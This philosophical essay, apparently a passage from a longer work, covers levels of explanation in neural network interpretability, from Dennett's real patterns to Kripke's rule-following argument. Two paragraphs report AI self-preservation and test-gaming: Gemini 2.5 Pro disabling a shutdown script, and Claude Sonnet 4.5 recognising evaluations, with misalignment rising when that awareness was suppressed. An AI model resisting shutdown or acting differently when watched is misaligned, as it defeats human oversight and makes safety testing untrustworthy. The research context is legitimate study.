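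The shortcut of predicting a glider's path is less reliable than applying the rule for cells, which has no exceptions, because stray cells can destroy the glider. Dennett accepts that lower-level predictions take precedence when the two levels conflict. He thinks people still have good reason to use the higher level, because the lower one usually takes far too much calculation.

Mathematicians have proved that gliders and other shapes can form a universal Turing machine, a device that can run any program. Dennett imagines one that plays chess against itself on a grid of trillions of cells. An observer could predict what it will do by updating the cells, by following the machine's symbols, or by working out white's best move. Working out the best move is by far the quickest method, but it's risky because the program may not play that move. A person who knew only about the cells could predict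 every one of them without realising that the machine was playing chess.

### Grammar without a matching circuit

A pattern can be real even if it doesn't exist in a clean form in the process that produces it. To show this, Dennett made another set of frames by scattering black dots around five positions in each row, which gave blurry bands. The program then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line at random and gave all three the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although the program had no rule for drawing them. Someone looking closely can distinguish these frames from the earlier ones, but Dennett thinks it can be rational to describe both sets simply as bars.

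Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, apply this idea to grammar. Their main example is subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must match "keys", not the nearer noun, "cabinet". They reproduce results for GPT-2, an early language model. When the subject was plural, GPT-2 always gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. When the subject was singular, it did so 79 percent of the time. People get 85 percent on this task.

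Futrell and Mahowald also cite an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained networks on English-like text in which the subject always stood next to its verb. In such text, a rule that matches the verb to its subject works as well as one that matches it to the nearest noun. When the researchers tested the networks on sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb, the networks preferred verbs that matched the subject. This is better evidence of a general rule than a high score on familiar sentences.

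Futrell and Mahowald expect the processes behind this behaviour to be messy and to match categories such as "grammatical subject" only loosely. They still hold that grammar is a real pattern in the model, because it gives a short description that supports predictions. They borrow Dennett's example of aliens who predict from atomic physics that a certain clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop. The aliens would make no mistakes, but they would miss that a person wants coffee. Similarly, a complete account of a model's circuits that never mentioned subjects would be hard to use and would leave out what many sentences have in common.

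They still want researchers to look for mechanisms. They imagine finding a single neuron whose value is positive exactly when one word has a certain grammatical relation to another, but add that no real experiment would give such a clean result. If researchers failed to find the relation in a model, their methods might have missed it, or the model might not use it.

In a commentary published with the article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Rawski and Heinz object that "linguistic structure is real" is a truism. They have a point if "real" means only passing Dennett's test, because a pattern as faint as the bars in frame E can pass it. The claim is more informative when it includes an amount, such as how much a grammar shortens the description of a model's output. Researchers have begun to measure this sort of reduction for explanations of small networks.

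In *The language of real patterns*, Nefdt and Ladyman relate real patterns to modal structure, which concerns what could or would happen as well as what does. They argue in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of language to the extent that they capture its modal structure. On this approach, a grammar has to fit the sentences a model would produce in other circumstances, not just those it has already produced.

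According to Futrell and Mahowald's reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Nefdt and Ladyman also suggest that Futrell and Mahowald have the account partly backwards. In the Game of Life, complex patterns emerge from a simple rule, whereas Futrell and Mahowald describe complex processes at the bottom, with the simpler rules of grammar as a summary of them. In a talk reported by UCT News in *Patterns of language*, Nefdt compared language itself to the Game of Life, arguing that languages emerge from simple rule-based systems of coordination.

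Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, and probably no single structure in the brain corresponds to that belief. The belief still helps others predict what they will say. Dennett's blurry bands support this answer, but only by showing that a simple pattern can come from many small events. The five-digit adder has a fairly simple algorithm inside it, and only experiments on language models can show whether such an algorithm also underlies their grammar.

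Millière (2026) claims in the title of his commentary that language models implement algorithms to solve linguistic tasks. Futrell and Mahowald report that he is sympathetic to real patterns but thinks the two of them may undersell mechanistic research, which could show in detail which algorithms the models have learned. They share his enthusiasm for this research but are more sceptical that it will give clean answers, because language models spread their computations over many parts and a flexible enough method can find structure that isn't there. They add that if linguistic competence required a circuit that implements a function exactly, human brains would lack that competence too.

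This disagreement is about the inside of the model, so the grammar of its output cannot settle it. Researchers who want to know whether a network computes carries have to look for a pattern in its internal activity, because a perfect adder and a giant lookup table of sums would show the same pattern in their outputs.

### Does the test depend on the language of description?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Brown's extra clause took 100 bits, but it might take 80 in a language with a short word for shifted edges. His description would then be 20 bits shorter than Jones's. An observer could even invent a name for a whole frame. If A to F were the only possible messages, even the noise in frame F would take just a few bits to send.

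Dennett considers this trick in a footnote. He replies that a system of description has to cover every possible frame, and there are so many that some names would need to be 900 bits long. This rules out a system that relies on names alone, but not one that names a single frame and uses bit maps for the rest. For example, the message 0 could stand for frame F, and 1 followed by a bit map could stand for any other frame. This system covers every frame, and its other messages are only one bit longer than their bit maps. It also describes F in one bit, so F now passes the compression test.

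Such tricks have mathematical limits. There are 2^900 possible frames but fewer than 2^800 messages shorter than 800 bits, so in any language fewer than one frame in 2^100 can have a description that short. A program written in one general-purpose programming language will also run in another with a translator added, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by no more than the translator's length. If translators take 1,000 bits, a 20-bit advantage for Brown could disappear in another language, but a saving of millions of bits will remain. However, translators can be arbitrarily long, because a language can have any number of favourites built in.

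Length alone therefore cannot separate real patterns from contrived ones, but prediction often can. Dennett treats each frame as a window on a much larger body of data, and his observers bet on dots they haven't seen. The one-bit name for frame F would not help them predict the next dot, whereas the rule for bars would help them predict more of the data behind frame D. Dennett contrasts the everyday psychology of beliefs and desires with astrology on the same grounds. Astrologers see elaborate patterns in events, but he says nobody has got rich by betting on them.

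Interventions provide another check. Dennett considers a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch", which would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing the sign's colour would affect the crowd less than changing its meaning, so a description in terms of what people believe identifies something that affects the crowd. The grammar experiments have a similar design. For every test sentence, GPT-2 gave "is" a higher probability after a singular subject than after a plural one. It gave "are" a higher probability after a plural subject in 95 percent of cases. The size of this effect does not depend on linguists' choice of the words "singular" and "plural".

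Even a successful prediction may depend more on the translation than on the pattern. To read chess moves off the Game of Life grid, an observer needs a scheme that assigns arrangements of cells to moves. If the scheme were as long as a full record of the game, describing the grid as chess would save nothing. The philosopher Millhouse has proposed a stricter test. According to a summary on the website Geometry Matters, the more complex an interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern is likely to be. Researchers who allow only linear alignment maps guard against the same problem.

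These checks do not help when two descriptions make equally good predictions, survive the same interventions and need equally simple translations. Dennett allows for such ties and lets the observer choose between the descriptions on practical grounds.

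## The view that the purpose of a description decides its level

Pragmatists think the purpose of a description decides its level, and not only when two descriptions are otherwise equally good. They hold that no description is good or bad until somebody says what it is for. An engineer who repairs the five-digit adder needs to know its circuit, while an accountant who relies on it needs to know which sums it gets wrong.

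### Who is asking

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, develops this idea into a "normative framework", an account of how researchers ought to explain machine-learning systems. Like Kästner and Crook, he follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys in calling a system opaque to anyone who does not know all of its relevant elements. Zednik takes these elements to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain the output. They might be magnetised bits of hardware, strings of binary digits or the goals that those strings represent. He considers all of them equally real and the explanations that cite them equally legitimate, which a pluralist would accept. But he adds that these explanations are not equally useful to everyone, so a person's role determines which elements to look for.

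Zednik turns Marr's three levels into four kinds of question by splitting the computational level in two. A what-question is about which outputs the system gives for which inputs. A why-question is about the features of the world that those inputs and outputs stand for, and how they are related. How-questions belong to the algorithmic level and where-questions to the implementational level.

His main example is a bank's system for estimating whether a loan applicant will repay. The teller who types in the details has what-questions, such as whether the date of birth starts with the year or the day. The loan officer has a why-question, because she needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a high financial risk. A rejected applicant and a regulator also have why-questions, such as whether a low income or a foreign birthplace led to the refusal. The engineers have how-questions, because the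 system might have learned a category like "foolhardy" that combines many facts about an applicant, which they would have to find before they could change it. Where-questions matter to engineers who choose or repair special hardware, and sometimes to a regulator who wants to know which country the data are in.

Zednik concludes that for several of these people, making the system transparent means looking at the world outside it rather than at its internals. He thinks European data protection law fits this, since an applicant's data belong to the applicant but the data structures belong to the company. The match between roles and levels is loose. Zednik assigns regulators why-questions in his main argument but adds how-questions in his conclusion. Regulators may well need both, because a system could infer an applicant's birthplace from other details without receiving it as an input.

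### Judging explanations by their use

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues find that incompatible explanations of one small network can all pass the usual tests. They then consider a more radical option, the pragmatist view that this doesn't matter as long as the explanation helps people predict or control the network. They cite a dispute over distributed alignment search. Critics argued that its swaps may activate dormant pathways, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the explanation still allows prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues think this clarification of aims resolves the dispute. It does clarify what the method is good for, but it doesn't answer the critics' question about which pathways the network uses when nobody intervenes.

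Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has since adopted a similar standard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, the team announced that it had turned away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. It now picks a safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. The team also wants the field to judge ambitious reverse-engineering by how much it helps with such tasks.

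Two of its examples show what this means for the level of description. In one, researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, that it would be shut down partway through a set of maths problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not have to look inside the network.

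The other example that *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses to argue for the change did require looking inside the model. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a misalignment rate of 0 percent, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activity associated with being tested, then subtracted that pattern while the model ran. The misalignment rate rose to about 8 percent. The researchers did not need to know the algorithm the model uses to recognise tests for this purpose, and they did not know it.

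Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online publication AI Frontiers, also recommend a high level of description, but for a different reason. They think large networks are complex systems like the atmosphere, which meteorologists study without tracing every molecule. They note that models often keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. They therefore prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons rather than single neurons or circuits. Their reason is a claim about networks, so evidence could refute it whatever anyone's purpose is. They also warn that a short explanation of a huge model will leave out rare cases, where the risks often are, but this applies equally to the high-level descriptions they favour.

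Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for more mechanistic work a month earlier and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that an MRI scan shows which brain areas are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron, so they think his comparison supports their view.

### Explanatory virtues

Usefulness is not the only standard on offer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, rank explanations by their "explanatory virtues", which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy, for instance, is the probability that the explanation gives to the data researchers already had, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data they had not yet seen. Another virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small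 edit to it would increase

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is its accuracy and k(E) measures its complexity. "It adds" is easy to vary as an explanation of the one-layer adder, because an exception for long carries costs only a few words and prevents many wrong predictions. A complete trace of a network's operations predicts nothing new, so it lacks fruitfulness. It is also easy to vary, since a small change to a single weight typically makes no difference to the network's performance.

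Simplicity is harder to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures of it, which they note may rank explanations differently. Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation, conciseness is the length of its description, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that would generate it. Suppose someone explains a perfect five-digit adder as a giant lookup table. The table is a single entity, so it does well on parsimony. It has ten billion entries to write out, so it does badly on conciseness. But a few lines of code could print all of it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low.

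How researchers measure a description's simplicity can affect its level. A sparse autoencoder redescribes a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A bigger dictionary may split a general feature into several narrow ones. Researchers usually measure simplicity by how few features are active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length instead avoided unwanted splitting and gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

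They also let researchers weight the virtues differently for different uses, but they think that for almost any use, a good explanation must be simple, fruitful and hard to vary. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can pick out one explanation, since it seems unreasonable to reject an entirely different account because it has one extra node.

### One classifier and three descriptions

An example shows when such descriptions compete. A tax office uses an image classifier to read handwritten digits. A taxpayer writes 1,200 on her form, the classifier outputs 7,200, and she contests the bill. Her 1 starts with a long upstroke, as many people in continental Europe write it. An engineer has to fix the classifier, and an auditor has to decide whether it treats people fairly.

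| Person | Description | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer | The classifier took this digit for a 7 because of its long upstroke | Erase the upstroke and run the image again |
| Engineer | Units that respond to the bar of a 7 also respond to long upstrokes, and they raise the score for 7 | Switch off those units and run the image again |
| Auditor | The classifier misreads 1s with long upstrokes more often than other 1s | Count the errors in a large sample of each |

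All three descriptions can be true at once. The engineer's is mechanistic. The other two are at a higher level, since neither mentions the network's parts, and the taxpayer's is less general than the auditor's because it covers one digit rather than many. None of the three people would get much help from another's description. The taxpayer can't do anything with a list of units, and the auditor can't judge fairness from one form.

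Suppose the office's scanner leaves a dark line above some digits, and the classifier treats that line as the bar of a 7. Erasing the upstroke would not change the classification, so the taxpayer's explanation would be false, even if it satisfied her. Zednik discusses a famous but probably apocryphal classifier with this kind of flaw. It learned to sort photographs of friendly and enemy tanks correctly by the weather, because the friendly tanks were all in sunshine and the enemy ones under cloud.

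Two engineers' explanations would also conflict if each claimed that a different group of units alone caused the misreading. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the algorithm in different places. The engineers' explanations meet this definition, but some conflicts do not. For example, the office might assure the auditor that the classifier uses only the taxpayer's ink, while the engineer writes in the notes that the scanner line caused the misreading. These statements have different purposes and levels, but they cannot both be true, because they imply different results if someone removes the line.

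### Choosing a question does not choose its answer

A realist can accept all of this and still insist that the answers don't depend on anyone's choice. The tax office can choose whether to investigate the upstroke or the units, but that choice doesn't affect whether erasing the upstroke changes the output. On this view, people's purposes help them choose among descriptions that are true regardless of those purposes.

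One of Zednik's own examples supports this reply. In 2018, Hupkes and colleagues studied networks that evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading from left to right. A network could work out each bracket before using the result, in which case it should have −1 stored after reading the 3, because 2 − 3 = −1. Or it could keep a running total and flip signs where necessary, in which case it should have 6, because 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. Both methods end with the correct answer, −1. The researchers used probes to read the stored value from the network's activity, and the results fitted the running total better. They had chosen the question and both candidate answers, but they could not choose which one would fit. (An intervention would have been stronger evidence than a probe.)

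An explanation can also suit its audience without describing anything the network has learned. The tax office might give the taxpayer a heatmap, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. Zednik thinks heatmaps can answer why-questions if the highlighted parts look like something recognisable. But Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2020 paper that found one method's heatmaps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. Those heatmaps could hardly show what the network had learned in the randomised layers. Zednik's examples come from a different method, so this result does not refute them, but it shows that a convincing heatmap is not enough to establish what a network has learned.

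The same problem affects interventions that seem to work. Google DeepMind's team says that a core difficulty in suppressing a model's awareness of tests is checking that the change in behaviour is not a side effect of the intervention. If subtracting the pattern from Sonnet 4.5 itself caused some of the bad behaviour, then 8 percent is not the rate at which the model would misbehave when it does not suspect a test.

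*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this thinking to the level as well as the answer. Researchers usually begin with an explanatory object, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, and tend to assume that they have found the right level if their method gives promising results. The paper proposes that they treat the object as an empirical hypothesis, first saying precisely what they are trying to explain and then testing the object against evidence from neighbouring levels. Neuroscientists, for example, could still read information about a task from activity in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to that information, so a study of only the selective neurons would have missed what the others carried.

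Our engineer could use the same approach. Suppose she finds a single unit that responds to bars and switches it off, but the classifier still misreads the digit. The single unit may be the wrong thing to explain the error with, and she should look for a pattern across many units. She should also check whether other units compensated for the missing one, since Hu and colleagues note that language models can partly repair themselves this way.

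They also advise researchers to look for whatever stays the same when conditions change. In some language models, the algorithm stays relatively consistent during training and across model sizes while the components that carry it out change, which favours describing those models by their algorithm. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote similar advice from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who recommended working at the level with the most invariances. Hu and colleagues do not expect one level always to be best, since the evidence might show that several levels each capture a different part of the mechanism.

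### Choosing the standard

A pragmatist can answer that people also choose the standards of a good explanation. Experiments may show which description is most stable, but not everyone needs a stable description. An engineer repairing one classifier needs to know about its particular units, even if a retrained copy would use different ones. A scientist studying how networks recognize digits in general needs to know what the copies have in common. The engineer and the scientist can agree on every experimental result and still prefer different levels.

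The explanatory virtues allow the same kind of choice. In the formula for being hard to vary, the complexity measure k determines how much accuracy an extra clause must add to be worth including. Compact proofs, a method Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend, make this trade-off explicit by turning an explanation of a network into a formal proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Running the network on every possible input gives the tightest guarantee but takes the most computation. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof, usually with a looser guarantee. A regulator might accept the extra computation for a tighter guarantee when a developer would not. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

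Researchers often leave their standards unstated. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls for them to examine the assumptions and explanatory strategies behind their work. Once standards are explicit, people can argue about them. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen how their theories would change the world, so a demand for foreseeable benefits might have discouraged their work. The DeepMind team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thought that too many already do. Experiments on a network could not settle this disagreement, because it is about the purpose of research.

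Choosing a standard does not determine which explanations meet it, and some purposes require a correct account of the mechanism. The auditor has to judge how the classifier will treat untested handwriting. A new scanner will fix the errors for everyone if they come from the scanner line, but if they come from the upstroke, people who write their 1s that way will keep getting the wrong bill.

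## The view that facts about a network cannot settle which rule it follows

Realists and pragmatists mostly agree that once someone has chosen a question about a network, experiments can answer it. Sceptics about rules deny that experiments can answer which rule the network follows. Their argument comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about people and the words they use.

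### 68 + 57

Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. He accepts that 125 is the sum of the two numbers, but he claims that she has never used "+" for addition. She has used it for a function that Kripke calls quus:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

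All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. If she meant quus, the answer that agrees with her past usage is 5. Most people have added numbers larger than 57, but as Feser (2012) points out in *Kripke contra computationalism*, everyone has some number they have never reached, and the sceptic can use that number instead.

Kripke's sceptic admits that his claim is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about the woman must make it false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, this fact must make it true that she meant addition and not quus. It must also determine what she ought to answer, so that 125 is correct and not just what she felt like writing. The sceptic lets her cite anything about her behaviour or her mind, and he assumes that her memory is perfect. He therefore thinks that there was nothing definite for evidence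 to be about, not just that she lacks evidence about what she meant.

She might reply that she learned a method for adding two numbers, which is to make two heaps of marbles, push them together and count. The sceptic answers that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles, when the result is 5. He can reinterpret any further instruction she offers in the same way. Sprevak (2008), in *Kripke's paradox and the Church–Turing thesis*, notes that the paradox applies to every term in natural language. Finding something special about arithmetic that protects the word "plus" would therefore not be enough to answer the sceptic.

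Quus resembles grue, a property that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for a puzzle about prediction. In one version, an object is grue if it is green and the date is before 2100, or if it is blue and the date is later. Every emerald examined so far was grue as well as green, yet nobody expects emeralds to be blue in 2100. Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026) give a numerical example in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*. The series 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each term doubles the last, with 10 if the rule is to add 2 and 4 in turn, and with 7,004 if the nth term is 1165n³ − 6989n² + 12814n − 6988.

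*Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* points out that Kripke himself draws the analogy with Goodman. But Goodman asks which claims about unseen cases the evidence supports, and anyone who waits until 2100 can look at the emeralds. Kripke asks what makes it true that "green" means green and not grue, and looking at more emeralds doesn't answer that.

### Machines and their malfunctions

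Kripke thought this argument applies to machines too, even though they may seem to escape it by running a definite program that someone could inspect. In the book he presents an argument he finds in Wittgenstein, but in a 1984 lecture on machines he spoke for himself, arguing against functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a computer program. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs the lecture from a transcript.

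Burgess defines "nultiplication" as the function that gives the product of two numbers if they are below some enormous limit, and zero otherwise. If the limit is larger than the number of particles in the visible universe, no machine will ever receive an input on which the two functions differ. We cannot establish that a pocket calculator multiplies by saying that it would give the product of any two numbers if it never broke down. Physics can establish that a gear has stuck, but not that this is a breakdown, because a calculator breaks down only if it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and that depends on which program it is supposed to be running.

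Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes the result as a circle, because we have to ignore a machine's breakdowns to know which function it computes, but we can't identify the breakdowns without knowing the function. A reader of Feser's post gives the example of a fuse, which has done its job when it burns out, although burning out counts as a failure for most circuit parts.

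Someone also has to choose how to read the machine's states. For example, an electronic gate might output a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high stands for 1, the gate computes "and". If low stands for 1, the same gate computes "or", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Burgess mentions this choice but sets it aside. Interpretability researchers make the choice explicitly when they propose an alignment map.

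This doesn't trouble people who use calculators, because the designers' intentions settle which program a calculator should run and how to read its display. The problem arises for an object that, in Kripke's phrase, just fell from the sky.

### What changes for a trained network

A network's weights determine its output for every input it can take, provided that the software always picks the most probable character. A network that adds two ten-digit numbers (shorter numbers get leading zeros) can take 10^20 possible pairs. Nobody could run them all, but the output for each pair is already fixed. If the network would output 5 for 68 + 57, that is true of it now, whether or not anyone has run that pair. The sceptic's appeal to a finite past is therefore much weaker here. Addition and quus give different answers for some pairs within the network's range, so at least one of them does not describe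 its outputs. Several readers of Feser's post rightly objected that anyone who understands a computer's wiring can work out what it will do with inputs it has never received.

The sceptic can still use numbers that are too long for the network. A function that gives the sum of any two numbers of up to ten digits, and 5 for anything longer, fits every output the network could ever produce. Kripke has a similar function for people, which differs from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to add in a lifetime. This matters little if the claim is only that the network adds ten-digit numbers, but it matters more if the claim is that the network has learned addition, because that claim covers numbers of any length.

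Error is a harder problem, since it arises within the range.

### A network that is right 99.7 percent of the time

Suppose that our ten-digit network handles carries correctly, except that a carry can pass through at most two consecutive columns whose digits sum to 9. In 558 + 443, the units column produces a carry, which passes through the tens and the hundreds, and the network correctly writes 1001. In 5558 + 4443, the carry reaches a third such column, the thousands. It changes the thousands digit to 0 and then stops, so the network's answer, without leading zeros, is 1 instead of 10001.

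A network could miss these rare long carries and still pass the ten-digit contest. The digits in a random column add up to 10 or more with probability 0.45, and to exactly 9 with probability 0.1. A carry followed by three columns that add up to 9 therefore has probability 0.45 × 0.1³ = 0.00045. Such a run can start in seven columns of a ten-digit problem, so it happens in about 0.315 percent of pairs, and the network is right on the other 99.7 percent.

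Like the one-layer adder, this network has two descriptions that fit every output. Either it adds, with mistakes on about 315 quadrillion pairs, or it computes a different function, which we might call short-carry addition, without mistakes. Its answer of 1 to 5558 + 4443 is wrong under the first description and right under the second.

Examining the network's components would not settle which rule it follows. Suppose that researchers find the components that track how far a carry has travelled and block it after the second 9. If their interventions work as predicted, they have good evidence that the network's algorithm is short-carry addition. They then know how the network arrives at 1, but not whether 1 is a mistake. The components that block the carry could be working parts of a short-carry adder or a defect in an ordinary one, and nothing in their weights distinguishes the two.

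If a flipped bit in a chip makes the network write 7, engineers can call that a malfunction, because the weights and the code specify what the chip should have computed. But when the network writes 1, the chip has performed every multiplication as specified. Training produced the weights, and no designer decided how far a carry should travel.

A realist can accept the sceptic's argument and still hold that there are facts about which function a network computes and which algorithm it uses. The argument counts only against rule-like descriptions that imply a standard of correctness, such as "it follows the rule of addition but sometimes slips".

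### Where a standard could come from

Many philosophers have tried to answer Kripke by appealing to dispositions, meaning what someone would do in various circumstances. On this view, the woman means addition because she would give the sum of any two numbers if asked. Kripke objects that she wouldn't, because some numbers are too long for her to read in her lifetime. If we imagine her with a larger brain and a longer life, we have no idea what she would do, and she might go mad. If we also suppose that she carries out her intention to add, we have assumed what we wanted to explain.

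If dispositions determine what a speaker means, some mistakes also become impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who is disposed to answer 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. On this view, she does not mean addition, and her answers are not wrong. Similarly, our network's dispositions are facts about it that fix which function it computes, but they include the disposition to answer 1. We could appeal instead to what it would answer under ideal conditions, for instance after more training, but choosing the training data requires deciding which answers are right. More training on correct sums might teach it to pass the carry on, while more training on short-carry sums would leave it as it is.

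Another approach is to prefer the simpler rule. In 1983 the philosopher David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things. Green is more natural than grue, and addition is more natural than quus. On his view, when two interpretations fit someone's usage equally well, the more natural one is correct. This would favor addition for numbers that are too long for the network, where addition and its artificial rivals fit the outputs equally well. If Lewis is right, the answer is also objective, although it depends on which functions are natural as well as on the network.

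Naturalness helps less with errors, because addition fits our network's outputs slightly worse than short-carry addition does, and we would have to decide how much misfit to accept. Simplicity gives different verdicts depending on whether the errors follow a pattern. A second network might fail on 0.315 percent of pairs with no pattern. Any exact description of its outputs would need a list of hundreds of quadrillions of exceptions, so "it adds, with mistakes" is far simpler. For the first network, one extra clause about carries covers every exception, so simplicity favours saying that it follows a different rule perfectly. By this standard, the more regular a mistake is, the less it counts as a mistake, yet a teacher would still say that a pupil who always forgot long carries was making mistakes in addition.

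The training objective looks like a more promising way to settle which rule a network follows, but similar appeals to natural selection in biology face two objections. Biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood, and some philosophers explain this by natural selection, since hearts spread because they pumped. Burgess doubts that selection gives the heart a purpose. An artificial heart has a purpose because its inventor intended it to pump, but natural selection has no intentions, so it explains only what the natural heart does. Feser reports a second objection from Buechner, that for any program selection might have given us, there is another with equal survival value.

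Training a network is a kind of selection, but people choose what it rewards. Suppose the developers trained our network on random pairs labelled with their sums. A sample of 1,000 pairs has about a 4 percent chance of containing no long carries, in which case addition and short-carry addition would score equally well. A sample of a million would contain about 3,150 pairs with long carries, and each wrong answer to one of them would lower the network's score. The training objective would then favour addition over short-carry addition and count 1 as a mistake. But it could not exclude a function that differs from addition only on pairs outside the sample. To exclude such a function, we have to appeal to the program that produced the labels, or to what the developers wanted.

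Selection can make an output a mistake, but the weights do not show what a network was selected for. Two networks, one trained on sums and the other on short-carry sums, could end up with identical weights by coincidence. Every probe and intervention would then give the same result on both. If training sets the standard, their shared answer to 5558 + 4443 is wrong for the first network and correct for the second. Similarly, a genuine banknote differs from a perfect forgery only in who printed it. That could be called a fact about the banknote, but examining the paper would not reveal it.

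The training objective may also set the wrong standard for a language model. Some of the text the model learns to predict contains wrong sums, and the objective rewards it for repeating them.

The answer usually associated with Kripke appeals to a community. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he attributes it to Wittgenstein but doesn't endorse it. On this view, we should stop looking for a fact that makes someone mean addition and ask instead when other people are entitled to say that the person means it. They are entitled to say so if the person's answers agree with theirs in enough cases. An answer is a mistake if the community would correct it.

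This explains why 1 is the wrong answer to 5558 + 4443, but it puts the standard entirely outside the network and raises the question of whose standard counts. Buechner (2018) asks in *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* which user of a computer gets to stipulate the function it computes, but leaves the question open. An engineer who needed short-carry addition for some device would want the answer 1, and our network would suit her perfectly. Even a community that agrees 1 is wrong can still argue about whether 99.7 percent accuracy is enough to call the network an adder.

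### Applying the argument to language models

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use*, compare a language model's training data to the woman's past sums. The data are finite, so success on them doesn't show that the model has acquired a rule. Researchers often test generalisation on examples that differ from the training data, but Barman and colleagues argue that this only adds another finite set of cases. They want tests of abstraction (replacing particular values with variables) and recursion (applying a procedure repeatedly to its own output), which they consider necessary for extending a rule.

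One test starts with a word problem about Janet, who has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model receives a letter for each quantity and has to produce the formula (a − b − c)d. It then has to apply its own formula to a second problem, about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. On 214 pairs of problems like these, the language models Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved the second problem directly with similar accuracy, 91.6 and 90.2 percent. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 percent.

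In the recursion test, the model receives a procedure for adding digit by digit and has to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. In the other 66, the steps it wrote down contained an error, so a correct sum is poor evidence that the model applied the procedure.

These tests reveal differences that an accuracy score does not show, but Kripke's argument is not a good reason for adopting them. A model that passed them all would still have passed only a finite number of tests, and some function like quus would fit its results. Barman and colleagues make much the same point about training a model on the intermediate steps of a calculation, and it applies equally to their own tests. A sceptic who takes quus seriously would therefore give these tests no more weight than any others. Ordinary induction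 is a better reason for using them: if a model succeeds with new quantities, longer numbers and separate steps, we have more reason to expect it to succeed elsewhere.

Barman and colleagues also report that accuracy collapses when numbers are longer than those in training, and write that the plus/quus problem predicts this. But the sceptic's argument applies just as much to a network, or a person, that adds correctly at every length, so it doesn't predict the collapse, and accuracy on longer numbers can't confirm or refute it. Their own results suggest a more ordinary explanation, that the collapse depends on how the models represent numbers. When they fine-tuned a small model on numbers of up to 20 digits, it got no sums right with numbers three or four digits longer, but it got 34 percent right when they marked digit positions differently. Researchers can investigate how these models represent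 numbers without deciding what constitutes following a rule.

They argue, more usefully, that a community's shared practice determines which answers are correct but doesn't establish what capacity produces them. People keep correcting one another's sums, whereas a model's answers under test are compared only with a fixed record of past judgements. We therefore need separate evidence for correctness and capacity. Arithmetic books give the correct answer to 5558 + 4443, and experiments on our network's components explain why it gives a different one.

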